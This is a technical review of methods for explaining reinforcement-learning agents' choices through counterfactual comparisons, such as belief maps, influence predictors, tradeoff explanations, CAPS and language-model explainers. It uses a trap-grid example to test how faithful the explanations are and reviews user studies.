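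Their proof is a task with two decisions. The agent first goes up or down, which brings no reward. Whichever way it went, it then chooses between an action worth 2 and one worth 1. There is no discounting, so going up and going down are both worth 2. Someone who sees only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which way the agent expects to go. The grid has the same problem if the trap's penalty is about 0.198 instead of 0.25. The start is then worth 0.387 whether the agent expects to walk through the trap or round the wall.

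This example shows that no method can work for every task. It doesn't prove the stronger claim suggested by the theorem's wording, that no method can work for any task with several optimal policies. The argument also assumes that the program has only the values. If it also has a simulator and the agent's rule for breaking ties, it can follow the policy and record what happens.

Yau and colleagues therefore record the expected future while the agent learns. Next to each Q-value, the program keeps a *belief map* $H(s,a)$, which contains the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. After each step it updates the map just as Q-learning updates the value:

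$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the best action in the next state. In the trap grid, the map for going east has a 1 for the first step, 0.729 for the step onto the trap and 0.531 for the step into the goal. The Q-value is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward, which is 0.729 × (−0.25) + 0.531 × 1 = 0.349.

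Yau and colleagues prove that this match is exact throughout training if the program stores both the map and the Q-values in tables whose entries all start at zero. The two match at the start because both give zero, and they keep matching because every update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions for both. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random numbers, although the maps still looked reasonable in the experiments.

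Because the map comes from training, it can show the agent's mistaken beliefs. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. A simulation with properly dealt cards would have shown the true risk, but not why the agent was so cautious.

The method needs a lot of memory. A grid of 100 squares with 8 possible moves has 800 combinations of state and action, and each combination needs a map with 800 entries, which makes 640,000 numbers in total. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best on problems small enough for tables. Towers and colleagues, whose own method splits the value by time, add that nobody has shown such maps to work in complex environments. As one remedy, Yau and colleagues propose recording visits to concepts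 people use, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states. These records would resemble the forecasts of Lin and colleagues, except that the agent wouldn't have to use them.

### Comparing two paths by the rewards near them

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also leave the agent alone and train additional models next to it. Each model, called an *influence predictor*, learns about one source of reward, such as the goal or a flight of stairs:

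$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

The formula uses the size of the reward but not its sign, so the value is high near the stairs as well as near the goal. When a user suggests another action, the program simulates the agent's path and the path that follows the user's action. It can also force a longer sequence of actions if the user has a whole path in mind. It then averages each influence over the squares of each path, drops the influences that hardly differ between the two, and fills in a sentence template to produce explanations such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

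For the trap grid, the explanation would be that the corridor passes through a region influenced by the trap and that going north feels safer, which is the right reason. It could add that the goal has more influence in the corridor, but the user wouldn't learn that the detour takes three moves.

Each predictor is calculated as if the agent will seek out that predictor's source of reward, even if the source is a trap, so the influence can be much higher than the danger the agent expects. In the grid, an agent seeking harm could step on and off the trap forever, so the trap's influence at the start is 0.959, although walking through the corridor incurs a penalty of only 0.182. This couldn't happen in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' own grid, where touching a dangerous object ended the run. But even there, a path right next to such an object has a high influence, although the agent would be safe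 if it never strayed. Averaging causes another problem, because a path with one trap and 50 safe moves gets a lower score than a path with the same trap and 5 safe moves.

To see how well the predictors matched the agent, the researchers subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. This action matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above 0.1.

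They also tried the method in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had to make tools and dig up a diamond. The program used 15 predictors and compared only the part of each path around the chosen action and the next five steps. It could explain, for example, that the agent fetched wood from a sparse forest because the dense one had zombies. The combined influences differed from the agent's own values by 3.13% on average over nine runs, much less than in the grid. This is probably because these predictors learned from the agent's actual behaviour and did not rely on the assumption that it would seek out each reward. All nine runs used the same agent and map, so the result may not carry over to other agents or maps.

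### Improvements the agent turned down

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a planning method whose explanations give amounts as well as reasons for a plan. A robot drives through a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and not disturb people. The planner models all three and minimises a weighted sum of their costs. It also calculates travel time, collisions and disturbance separately, so the explanation can give a travel time of 10 minutes or 0.8 expected collisions.

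Disturbance has no natural unit, so a total such as 4 points would mean nothing to a user. The program instead counts locations and reports that the robot will be "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

The program also chooses the alternatives. For each quality that could be better, it looks for a plan that improves that quality by at least a certain amount and keeps the other costs as low as possible. These plans are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other plan is better in one respect without being worse in another. The robot has three qualities, so the user sees at most three alternatives. If the program required only a tiny improvement, it might find a plan almost identical to the robot's own. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the designer ask for a larger improvement and accept a smaller one if necessary.

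Suppose a planner in the grid treats stepping on the trap as being as bad as 5 extra moves. The corridor then counts as 12 moves and the northern route as 10. Following the template of Sukkerd and colleagues, the explanation would be: "I could save 3 moves by taking the corridor. However, I would step on a trap. I decided not to do that because saving 3 moves is not worth stepping on a trap." I find this the clearest explanation in this grid because the user can disagree with it, and someone who doesn't mind the trap now knows what to change.

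However, the program's explanations wouldn't include a user's path that was both slower and more dangerous, because such a path isn't Pareto-optimal. To answer "Why not my path?", the program would have to calculate the same three qualities for that path, which is possible with the model.

### What each method needs

Reward decomposition, as Juozapaitis and colleagues use it, requires the agent to learn with separate rewards. There are two ways to get similar numbers for an agent that is already trained. In the first, *TalkToAgent* gives the code of the reward function to a language model, which finds the components and rewrites the code to return each of them. The program then simulates the agent and adds up each component over the simulation. The rewritten code could be wrong, so other language models check it and suggest corrections. A simpler additional check would be to compare the sum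 of the components at every step with the original reward.

The other way is to use the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, which can also predict each component of the reward separately. For the trap grid, it would predict a loss of 0.25 at step 4 and a gain of 1 at step 7 if the agent goes east, and a gain of 1 at step 10 if it goes north. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yau and colleagues, because the program learns from new experience as well as from the policy.

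| Method | What the designer must supply | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Named components of the reward | Learns one Q-value per component |
| Embedded self-predictions | Features people understand | Needs a different network, trained from the start |
| Belief maps | A manageable set of states and their rewards | Unchanged, but the maps must learn during its training |
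| Experiential Explanations | Named sources of reward, prepared sentences and a simulator | Unchanged, but the predictors must learn during its training |
| *TalkToAgent* | The code of the reward function and a simulator | None |
| Method of Ruggeri and colleagues | Named rewards or events, and recorded steps | None |
| Method of Sukkerd and colleagues | A full model of the task and of every quality | None, but the planner must solve a new problem for each alternative |

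For a new agent, reward decomposition seems the easiest place to start, because many reward functions are already sums and the designer only has to keep the parts separate. For an agent already in use, the methods that leave it unchanged are more practical, but they describe the results of its actions, which may differ from the estimates it used to choose them. If the agent avoids the corridor because it estimates the trap's penalty at 0.5 when the true figure is 0.25, a simulation will show 0.25, and the user won't learn about the mistake.

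## Writing the comparison as a sentence

A program that has simulated both paths and looked up the agent's values has far more numbers than the user wants. It needs rules for which difference to mention, in what unit, how precisely, and with what statement of uncertainty. Here are four possible answers to "Why not my path?" in the original grid:

1. "Going north has a Q-value of 0.387, while going east has 0.531."
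2. "Going north has a 100% chance of reaching the goal, and so does going east."
3. "Your path takes 10 moves, mine takes 7."
4. "Looking 30 moves ahead, I expect your path to take 10 to 13 moves and mine 7 to 9."

The first answer describes only the agent's estimates. It stays true even if those estimates are wrong, but the user can't check it or use it. The second answer is about the world. The agent would always arrive by either route, as it claims, but that is no reason to go east. The 79% and 86% from the conversion formula are both false, though they would look like a reason. The third answer is also about the world, and anyone can check it by counting squares.

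The fourth only makes sense if chance affects the moves. Each of its ranges covers about 95% of runs if one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it is. The program therefore needs both the failure rate and the floor plan to get the answer right.

Users can misread such ranges. These two don't overlap, but the northern path would be quicker in about one in 180 pairs of runs. If three moves in ten failed, the ranges would be about 10 to 19 and 7 to 14. A user might take the overlap to mean that the paths are about equally long, although the northern one would take 4.3 more moves on average. "Yours usually takes about 4 moves longer" would then be a better answer.

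The sentence should include the horizon if it affected the result. A program that stopped simulating the northern path after 8 moves should print only that the path takes more than 8. A horizon of 30 is more than enough for both paths, so it could be left out of the fourth answer. The ranges also don't account for errors in the simulator. If its training data never included a shut gate, it may produce a narrow range around the wrong number.

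### Finding the difference worth mentioning

One template from van der Waa and colleagues begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a". It then lists the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes that follow. The opening is useful because it gives the horizon, but "will" sounds certain even when the program has simulated only the most likely run.

The step that removes whatever the two runs share works on sets of situation-outcome pairs. A set contains each member only once, so this step also removes differences in how often something happens. Suppose the agent's path crosses one forest square and the user's path crosses five. Both sets contain "in the forest" once, so the program reports no difference, even if the forest is the only reason for the agent's choice. If the program counted the squares, it could tell the user, "Yours crosses five forest squares,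 mine crosses one."

The method can also report a difference that isn't there. Each situation is a complete list of yes-or-no features, so "in the forest, next to a wall" and "in the forest, away from walls" count as different situations. If one path contains the first and the other contains the second, the program would mention the forest even though both paths cross the same amount of it. Comparing each feature separately would avoid this.

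The direction of the subtraction also matters. The simpler version keeps only the consequences unique to the agent's own course. If the trap is on the user's path, the explanation omits it, even though it is the answer to "Why not my path?" Van der Waa and colleagues also offer a version that keeps the consequences unique to each course, which is the version required to answer this question.

A second template contains the phrase "These actions prevent me from", but the program as printed completes it with outcomes from the agent's own simulated path. When the agent is about to reach the goal, the program would therefore output that the agent's actions prevent it from doing so. The program should instead insert outcomes that occur only on the alternative path.

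The sentence about saving 3 moves but stepping on a trap comes from a template by Sukkerd and colleagues, which ends by saying that the improvement isn't worth the loss. In their example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would have 0.4 more collisions on average. "Not worth" is accurate here because the planner weighs minutes against collisions. The same claim about a learned agent needs separate reward components to support it.

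If nothing can be improved, the program reports that the plan already has the best possible values. In the original grid, the user would learn that the agent's route is the quickest, but not that their own route takes three more moves.

### Units and decimal places

Cruz and colleagues describe both actions by their chance of success. In one example, the robot compared a move that had no chance of success with one that had a 73.6% chance. Using the same measure makes the comparison easy to follow, but the word "because" is only justified if the agent ranks the actions in the same order as their percentages.

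The percentages in the template don't always explain the agent's choice. Suppose again that the corridor has a trapdoor that ends one run in five. Going east is worth 0.425 and going north 0.387, so the agent still goes east. The template would produce "I did not go north because it has a 100% probability of reaching the goal, while going east has 80%." Both percentages are correct, but they are a reason to go north. The program should check for this before printing and, if necessary, add the difference in the number of moves: "East is three moves quicker, but it fails one time in five."

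Reporting 73.6% also implies more precision than a program is likely to have. If the estimate came from 100 independent runs, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82%. Justifying the decimal would take about three million runs, so "about three in four" is usually better. Rounding can't fix a faulty method, though. The estimates of 89.7% and 95.8% for two symmetric routes would still be misleading if rounded to 90% and 96%.

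Average event counts are also easy to misread. Sukkerd and colleagues' phrase "the expected number of collisions is 0.8" sounds like an 80% chance of a collision. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is about 55%. "About 8 collisions in 10 trips" gives the same average and is harder to misunderstand.

### Choosing which moves to explain

A user who wants to understand a whole route doesn't need a comparison for every step. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, explain only the moves in *critical states*, where the choice of action makes a large difference. For each action $a$ in state $s$, they calculate

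$$\omega(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a,s')\,\rho_{s'}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ and $\rho_{s'}$ is the value of that state, such as its expected distance from the destination. A state is critical if the highest and lowest $\omega$ differ by more than a threshold $\alpha$.

In the example, a robot crosses a map of 25 squares, and each move has a 10% chance of leaving it where it is. On square 10, it can go east or south. The expected number of remaining moves is 5.555 from the eastern square, 9.999 from the southern one and 6.666 from square 10. Going east gives 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 5.667, and going south gives about 9.667. The difference is 4, so square 10 is a critical state. These figures leave out the move the robot is about to make, so a sentence about the whole journey should add it and give about 7 moves for going east and 11 for going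 south.

With $\alpha = 0$, the robot makes four of the seven moves on its route in critical states. The same threshold would not shorten the explanation in the seven-move grid, because the agent could step back on any corridor square and lose two moves. A threshold of 2 would leave only the starting square in the explanation, where the best and worst first steps differ by three moves.

The measure compares the best action with the worst, but the user may have asked about neither. A square with two equally good routes and a cliff would count as critical, yet the program could not give a useful explanation for choosing one route over the other.

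Chen and colleagues turn the numbers into sentences such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." This sentence leaves out the alternative and the size of the difference. Their summary of a route ends with "All other decisions result in equivalent routes", which is guaranteed only if the threshold $\alpha$ is 0. If $\alpha$ is 2, another decision could make the route up to two moves longer.

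The program also generates a second reason for a move, that it "leads to the most flexible future route". It counts the options in the critical states that could follow, which gives 4 for east and 2 for south. But if the robot only minimises distance, flexibility played no part in its choice. It would then be accurate to say that going east also leaves more options, but not that the robot chose east because of this.

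### Words for situations

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes CAPS, a method in which users supply the vocabulary. They provide short descriptions such as "car moves right", each of which a small program can test against a state. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, groups similar states into clusters, and draws a graph of how the agent moves between them.

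One method labels each cluster with the descriptions that hold in more than a chosen share of its states. One label for the pole-balancing game includes the phrase "cart is either on the left or in the middle". An older method, which required a description to hold in every state, found no label for that cluster. Because the newer method's labels need not hold in every state, a label may be false for the state a user asks about.

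CAPS joins descriptions with "or" if they exclude each other or aren't strongly correlated, and with "and" otherwise. This rule can produce the wrong word. Suppose two descriptions each hold in 95% of the states, independently of each other. CAPS joins them with "or" because their correlation is zero, even though both hold in about 90% of the states. If a description holds in every state, its correlation with the others isn't defined. Counting how often the descriptions hold together would be simpler and more reliable.

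To answer "what if" questions, CAPS forces a different action in a critical cluster and then lets the policy continue. It reports how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely the agent is to fail. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one label on the graph gives 47 remaining steps and a 0% chance of failure. The chance of failure is an average over the cluster, so if a cluster combined a safe state with one where the agent fails 20% of the time, CAPS would report 10%, which is wrong for both states.

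CAPS also has its own definition of critical. For stochastic policies, it marks the 10% of clusters where the policy is most certain of its action. Chen and colleagues measure how much the choice of action affects the outcome, which seems better for choosing what to explain. An agent may be completely certain of its action in the grid's corridor, even though a mistake there wastes only two moves.

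### What the robot would have had to believe

Stein's *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* studies a simulated robot that searches a building for a goal it can't see. A neural network uses camera images to estimate three things about each opening into unexplored space: the chance that it leads to the goal, how far the robot would travel to reach the goal that way, and how far it would travel exploring a dead end. The robot picks the opening with the lowest expected total distance. Its explanation describes how these estimates would have to change for it to prefer the opening the user chose.

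Suppose the agent in the grid can't see the end of the corridor. It assigns an 80% probability to the corridor leading to the goal in 7 moves. If the corridor is a dead end, the agent loses 4 moves and then takes the northern route, which is certain to take 10. Trying the corridor first takes 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (4 + 10) = 8.4 moves on average, so the agent goes east. The two choices would take the same number of moves on average if the probability were about 57%. The explanation could then be: "I would have gone north if I had thought the corridor was less than 57% likely to lead to the goal. I thought it was 80% likely."

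This explanation changes the agent's beliefs rather than its action, so it doesn't describe what would happen on the user's path. But it shows the user which belief to question, and someone who knows the corridor is closed could correct the agent.

With many openings, the program can't solve for a single number, so it adjusts the neural network in small steps until the robot prefers the user's choice. To keep the explanation short, it uses only the most important estimates (four in the main example) to guide the adjustment. It then inserts the changes in those estimates into fixed phrases.

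However, all the estimates come from the same network, so the unlisted ones change too. Stein considers the explanation accurate because adjusting the network until the listed estimates change by the stated amounts would change the robot's choice. A user would probably assume that the listed changes alone are enough to change the choice, which isn't guaranteed.

Stein tested whether the changes were useful by applying them to the robot in 50 of its worst runs. The method succeeded in 37 runs when it used four estimates and in 43 when it used all of them, and the average distance fell by about a quarter in both cases. Some failures occurred because the adjustment never changed the robot's choice, so there was no valid explanation to print. Stein leaves open whether people would understand "much less likely" better than exact numbers.

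### Language models that choose the calculation

Templates only work for questions the designer foresaw. A language model can interpret a freely worded question, choose the right calculation and write the answer. *TalkToAgent* divides this work among five language-model agents. A coordinator chooses the tool and its settings, a coder writes any new program, an evaluator checks it, a debugger suggests fixes, and an explainer writes the answer.

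The user can ask which features influenced an action, as well as about the held actions, changes of style and replacement policies described earlier. An earlier system by Xi-Jia and colleagues (2025) used a language model only for questions about features.

To test the coordinator, the researchers generated 90 questions about the water tanks and repeated the test ten times. These are the shares of questions for which it chose the right kind of tool:

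| Model | With sample questions in its instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

The best model therefore sent about one question in 40 to the wrong tool. Most errors involved style requests such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have handled, so some may have been harmless. Newer models would probably do better, but questions from real operators may be harder than the researchers' questions.

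Replacement policies are riskier because the coder has to write a new program for each one. The researchers tested ten such requests seven times, with up to ten attempts each. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error. A program counted as a success if it ran and the evaluator saw no sign that the coder had misunderstood the request.

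The evaluator caught some mistakes, such as a program that didn't always run a pump at full power when the water was low. But in the printed algorithm, it checks only programs that have already needed a repair. A first attempt that runs without an error is accepted unchecked, even if it implements the wrong policy. The evaluator should check every program, as the paper's description suggests it does.

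### Language models that supply the reasons

The explainer receives the user's question, the plots from the simulation and a description of the system. It then writes a short answer, which can vary from run to run even though the simulation results stay the same. The researchers judged these answers only qualitatively, so their error rate is unknown.

One printed answer shows why such a rate matters. When the tanks' target levels change, the water level in tank 1 at first moves the wrong way. The user asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite of its usual actions to prevent this. According to the paper's main text, the opposite actions immediately reduced the problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2 and harmed control overall. According to the answer printed in the supplement, they amplify the problem and destabilise both tanks. The answer omits the improvement in tank 1, which is what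 the user asked about.

The answer also gives the strong coupling between the tanks as a cause. This is plausible because the tanks are connected, but the explainer's description of the system already included the coupling. The simulation showed what happened to the water levels, not whether the coupling caused it.

In the grid, a language model that receives only the numbers 10 and 7 can write "Your path takes three more moves", which adds nothing to the calculation. If it also receives the floor plan, it might write "I avoided the gate because it could have trapped me." This reason is false, because the agent gets no penalty when the gate shuts behind it and would still go east if the gate stayed open. It sounds reasonable because the gate does shut behind the agent.

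In a safer design, the language model would choose the calculation and the phrasing, and the program would supply the numbers and a list of permitted reasons. For the original grid, the only permitted reason would be the three extra moves. The model could still mention the gate to help the user picture the route, but not as the agent's reason for going east.

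## Checking that the stated comparison is true

Suppose a user asks "Why not my path?" and the agent answers "Your path takes 10 moves, mine takes 7." The user will take this to mean that the two paths would take 10 and 7 moves, that the agent expects this, and that it went east for this reason. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) similarly distinguishes between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes.

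### How the claims come apart

Suppose the northern route took 12 moves when the agent learned its Q-values, but builders have since removed a bend and shortened it to 10. The sentence now correctly describes the floor, but the agent's Q-value for going north is still 0.9¹¹ = 0.314, which corresponds to a 12-move route.

Conversely, a stated comparison can be false about the floor but still give the agent's reason. If the route took 10 moves during training and builders have since cut a door in the wall that shortens it to 5, "10 moves" is no longer true, but the agent still expects it and goes east because of it. The blackjack agent in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* had this kind of fault, since it stopped taking cards because it overestimated a risk.

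An agent can also predict the route lengths correctly but choose for another reason. If an agent doesn't discount future rewards and the northern route has a trap with a penalty of 0.25, going east is worth 1 and going north is worth 0.75, however long the routes are. The agent's forecasts of 7 and 10 moves may be correct, but it avoids the northern route only because of the trap.

Finally, some agents learn a policy directly, without estimating values. Such an agent may have learned to go east because the three extra moves lowered its return during training. In that case, the extra moves are the reason for its choice, even though it does not forecast 10 moves.

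### Running both courses

To find out what would happen, a tester runs both courses from the same state, following the instructions the sentence describes, and counts the moves and successes. In the grid, one run of each is enough. But if one move in ten failed and left the agent where it was, the northern route would take 11.1 moves on average and the corridor 7.8, and only 35% of northern runs would take exactly 10 moves. With 100 runs of each course, the averages would be accurate to about 0.2 moves, enough to show that "10 moves" should be "about 11".

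Checking a comparison of success rates takes more runs. In the example from Cruz and colleagues, the robot estimates an 89.7% chance of success for one route and 95.8% for the other. If those were the true rates, a tester would need about 280 runs of each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The test also needs a different source from the one that produced the sentence. A simulator whose training data never included a shut gate will give the same wrong answer, 9 moves, however often it is run. The real environment is the best check, but the user's path may be too dangerous to try there. The tester should also include actions that the agent rejects, since Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasts had their largest errors on those actions.

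*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports how often its counterfactuals are correct when the program may use 100, 200 or 300 simulation runs, and compares the results with those of two other methods, one of them random. It also reports how far each counterfactual is from the original example. Both figures are useful because a method could find correct counterfactuals more easily by changing the example a lot, but neither measures what an agent expects.

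### Comparing the sentence with the agent's forecasts

Checking a program's conversion of a Q-value of 0.387 into 10 moves requires a more detailed forecast from the agent, because repeating the conversion would give the same answer. The forecast could be separate predictions of the next rewards, which Towers and colleagues added. If an accurate agent in the grid makes at least ten such predictions, the reward for going north will appear in the tenth, and the tester can compare that with the number of moves stated in the sentence.

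In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The separate predictions have the drone reaching the chest on move 5 and the coins on moves 2 to 5. The claim "Going up brings nothing until move 5" matches these predictions, but "The chest is further away than any of the coins" doesn't, because the drone also reaches the last coin on move 5. The two Q-values alone aren't enough to check either claim.

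The belief map from *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, which records expected future visits, can serve the same purpose. The tester can multiply the map by the rewards to check that the result matches the agent's Q-values, and then look up whether the agent expects to go round the wall.

An agent's forecasts may differ from a simulation even when neither contains a mistake. In the paper's pole-balancing experiment, the simulator had no randomness, so every rerun from the same start gave the same result. But the agent received only rounded measurements, which could take 162 combinations, and its belief map predicted the future with much less certainty than the simulation. An explanation could therefore correctly state the pole's exact angle 20 steps later even though the agent expected nothing that precise. The paper also lists other causes of a mismatch, such as an environment that has changed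 since training and biases in the learning method.

### Removing the stated disadvantage

If the agent goes east because the northern route is three moves longer, it should switch once the northern route is shorter than the eastern corridor. The designer tests this in the original grid by shortening the northern route and letting the agent learn the new floor. When the route takes 9 or 8 moves, going north is worth 0.430 or 0.478, so the agent should still prefer the corridor, which is worth 0.531. At 7 moves the two are equal, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. At 6 moves going north is worth 0.590, so the explanation passes if the agent switches.

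When the trap is on the fourth square of the corridor, the agent goes north, and the user asks why it didn't take the corridor. The reply "Mine takes 10 moves, yours takes 7" fails the test because the agent still goes north when the designer makes both routes 7 moves long. Going north is then worth 0.531 and the corridor 0.349. The reply "Yours crosses a trap" passes because removing the trap restores the original grid, where the agent goes east.

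The result is harder to interpret if the trap is on the user's path. Suppose it is on the fourth square of the northern route instead, and the corridor is safe and worth 0.531 as before:

| Northern route | 10 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|
| With the trap | Worth 0.205, agent goes east | Worth 0.408, agent goes east |
| Without the trap | Worth 0.387, agent goes east | Worth 0.590, agent goes north |

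The route's length affects the agent's choice, even though shortening the route doesn't make the agent switch. With the trap gone, the three extra moves are enough to keep the agent in the corridor. The designer should therefore also run the reverse test, which keeps the stated disadvantage and removes all the others. The agent that doesn't discount would fail both tests, because without the trap it is indifferent between the routes, whatever their lengths. For the ordinary agent, the best explanation mentions both the extra moves and the trap.

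The agent has to find out about the change. If it stores its Q-values in a table, it will keep going east until it has tried the new northern route, however short that route is. But retraining can also remove a mistake that caused the original choice, such as a badly wrong Q-value for going north, so the retrained agent might pass the test for a reason the old one never had. An agent that receives a picture of the floor can respond to a changed picture without retraining, provided the picture isn't too different from those it trained on.

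Raising the stored Q-value of going north above 0.531 to see whether the agent switches would prove nothing, because any agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value would switch, whatever had made the value low.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) finds explanations by searching for similar changes to the environment that would make the agent behave as an observer expected. In the original grid, shortening the northern route would be one such change.

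### The agreement tests of Cruz and colleagues

The most detailed published check of the success percentages is in *Explainable robotic systems*. Over 300 training runs in the six-room task, it compares the formula and the learned estimate with the counts of successful runs. As a control, the researchers added 20% random noise to the counts. The table gives the mean squared errors for the three actions available in the first room:

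| Estimate compared with the counts | All moves succeed | 10% of moves go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.0065 to 0.0095 | 0.0045 to 0.0068 |
| Learned | 0.0110 to 0.0178 | 0.0153 to 0.0171 |
| Counts with noise | 0.0187 to 0.0245 | 0.0166 to 0.0271 |

The formula did best in both versions. Both estimates also correlated highly with the counts, and the control correlated less. The researchers conclude that either method can replace the counts.

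This is weak evidence that the percentages are true. All the curves start low and rise together as the robot learns, so they would correlate even if they contained no information about which action is better. For example, one could estimate each action's chance of success as the average of all three counts. After 50 runs in the version without straying moves, the counts were 48%, 70% and 64%, so the estimate would be 61% for every action. Its squared errors would be 0.016, 0.009 and 0.001, and they would shrink as the three curves converged. This estimate might therefore score about as well as the formula over all of training, although it could never explain why the robot chose one action over another.

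The control is also easy to beat, because its error depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add. Half as much noise would cut its squared error to roughly a quarter, about 0.005 to 0.006 in the version where moves never go astray. Its error would then have been lower than the formula's for all three actions. Even with the full 20% noise, the control had a lower error than the learned estimate for one action in the version where moves could go astray.

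More fundamentally, the counts include failures from early training and from exploration, so an estimate could score badly for being closer than the counts to the trained robot's success rate. In the version with straying moves, the learned estimate ended slightly above the counts. The researchers attribute this to the estimate's lack of discounting, but the counts aren't discounted either, so old failures in the counts seem a more likely cause.

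A better test would stop the training, force each first action a few hundred times and count how often the final policy succeeds.

The formula is also too inaccurate to support the explanations built on it. It is typically off by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the robot's 89.7% and 95.8% are only 6 points apart.

### Recalculating the published percentages

Anyone can check whether a published percentage follows from the Q-value printed with it. The table applies the formula to examples from Cruz and colleagues, using a final reward of 1 for the rooms and the total reward of 3 for the robot arm:

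| Action | Q-value | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, move right | 0.621 | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Rooms, move left | 0.744 | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| Arm, grab an object | 0.465 | 60.8% | 59.5% |
| Arm, move left | 0.161 | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Arm, move right | 0.237 | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Only the first pair matches. A result of 95.8% would require a Q-value of about 0.824. Averaging over several robots can't explain the difference, because the formula's curve flattens as Q-values rise, so the average of the robots' percentages would be at most the 93.6% calculated from their average Q-value. The later paper used percentages from both the counts and the formula, so 95.8% could have come from the counts. But *Explainable robotic systems* prints the same pair for moving right and attributes both numbers to the formula. For the arm, the researchers smoothed their curves, which might explain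 the small differences but probably not a 10-point difference.

A matching pair shows only that somebody applied the formula correctly. The 89.7% is still false for a trained robot that never fails.

### What other fidelity scores measure

Recent papers also report fidelity, but most don't use the word to mean that a comparison is true. *ReShap* (2026) replaces the agent's policy with a simpler one and defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which both pick the same action. In the grid, a tester who took the states from the agent's own runs would check only the corridor, so the simpler policy could score 100% and still lead to a wrong answer about the north.

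*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. Blocking the corridor would add three moves to the agent's route, which would confirm that the corridor matters. But the test wouldn't check the stated length of the user's path, because the score would be the same whether the explanation gave 10 moves or 12.

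*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because it checks stated numbers. Its method adds an expected return and a risk to each cluster of states in a CAPS graph. They tested it on a task of steering past obstacles to a goal, using about 2,000 steps per agent and averaging over five graphs. The graph correctly predicted an undisturbed agent's action 63.4% of the time, but only 32% to 34% of the time for three agents with added safety measures.

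The error was 26% to 39% for the expected return and 33% to 63% for the risk. The paper's introduction claims an error in risk of less than 33.5%, but only one of the five cases in its results is below that. These are normalised errors, so 40% doesn't mean a stated risk is wrong by 40 percentage points. They also don't measure how often a comparison would be wrong. A graph that overstated the risk of two actions by the same amount would still give the correct difference, while much smaller errors in opposite directions could make the safer action appear riskier.

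The same study checks the stated reasons directly. Two of the agents have a separate safety policy that can overrule the main one, and the graph labels each action as a safety decision or a task decision. Shefin and colleagues compared these labels with the policy that had actually made each decision. The labels were correct 94.7% of the time for one agent and 59.2% for the other. The main policy made most of the first agent's decisions, so labeling every action a task decision would probably also have scored well for that agent.

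## Testing whether the explanation helps people

A counterfactual explanation can be true without teaching the user anything, so researchers have to test it on people. Some ask people to rate explanations, while others check whether reading one makes people better at a task, such as predicting the agent's next move.

### How useful people find an explanation

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw eight robot actions in pictures or videos, two from each of four scenarios: a small grid, the six-room task, the robot arm, and a real robot doing the six-room task. After each action, the robot answered a question about it, and the person rated the answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). Each answer used either Q-values or probabilities of success, chosen at random.

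The researchers discarded the roughly 20% of people who took less than five minutes, which left 183. The table shows average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, from the 84 people who put their knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10 and the 22 who put it at 8 to 10:

| Answer | Little knowledge | Much knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of one action | 1.38 (2.15) | 7.41 (2.06) |
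| Q-values of two actions | 2.50 (2.68) | 7.26 (2.08) |
| Chance of success of one action | 7.25 (2.93) | 8.58 (1.16) |
| Chances of success of two actions | 7.88 (2.63) | 8.15 (1.17) |

People with little knowledge clearly preferred percentages, rating them 7.56 on average against 1.94 for Q-values, a gap of about two standard deviations. The paper's significance tests compare each average only with 5, the midpoint of the scale, but the gap is so large that a direct test between the two would almost certainly find the difference significant.

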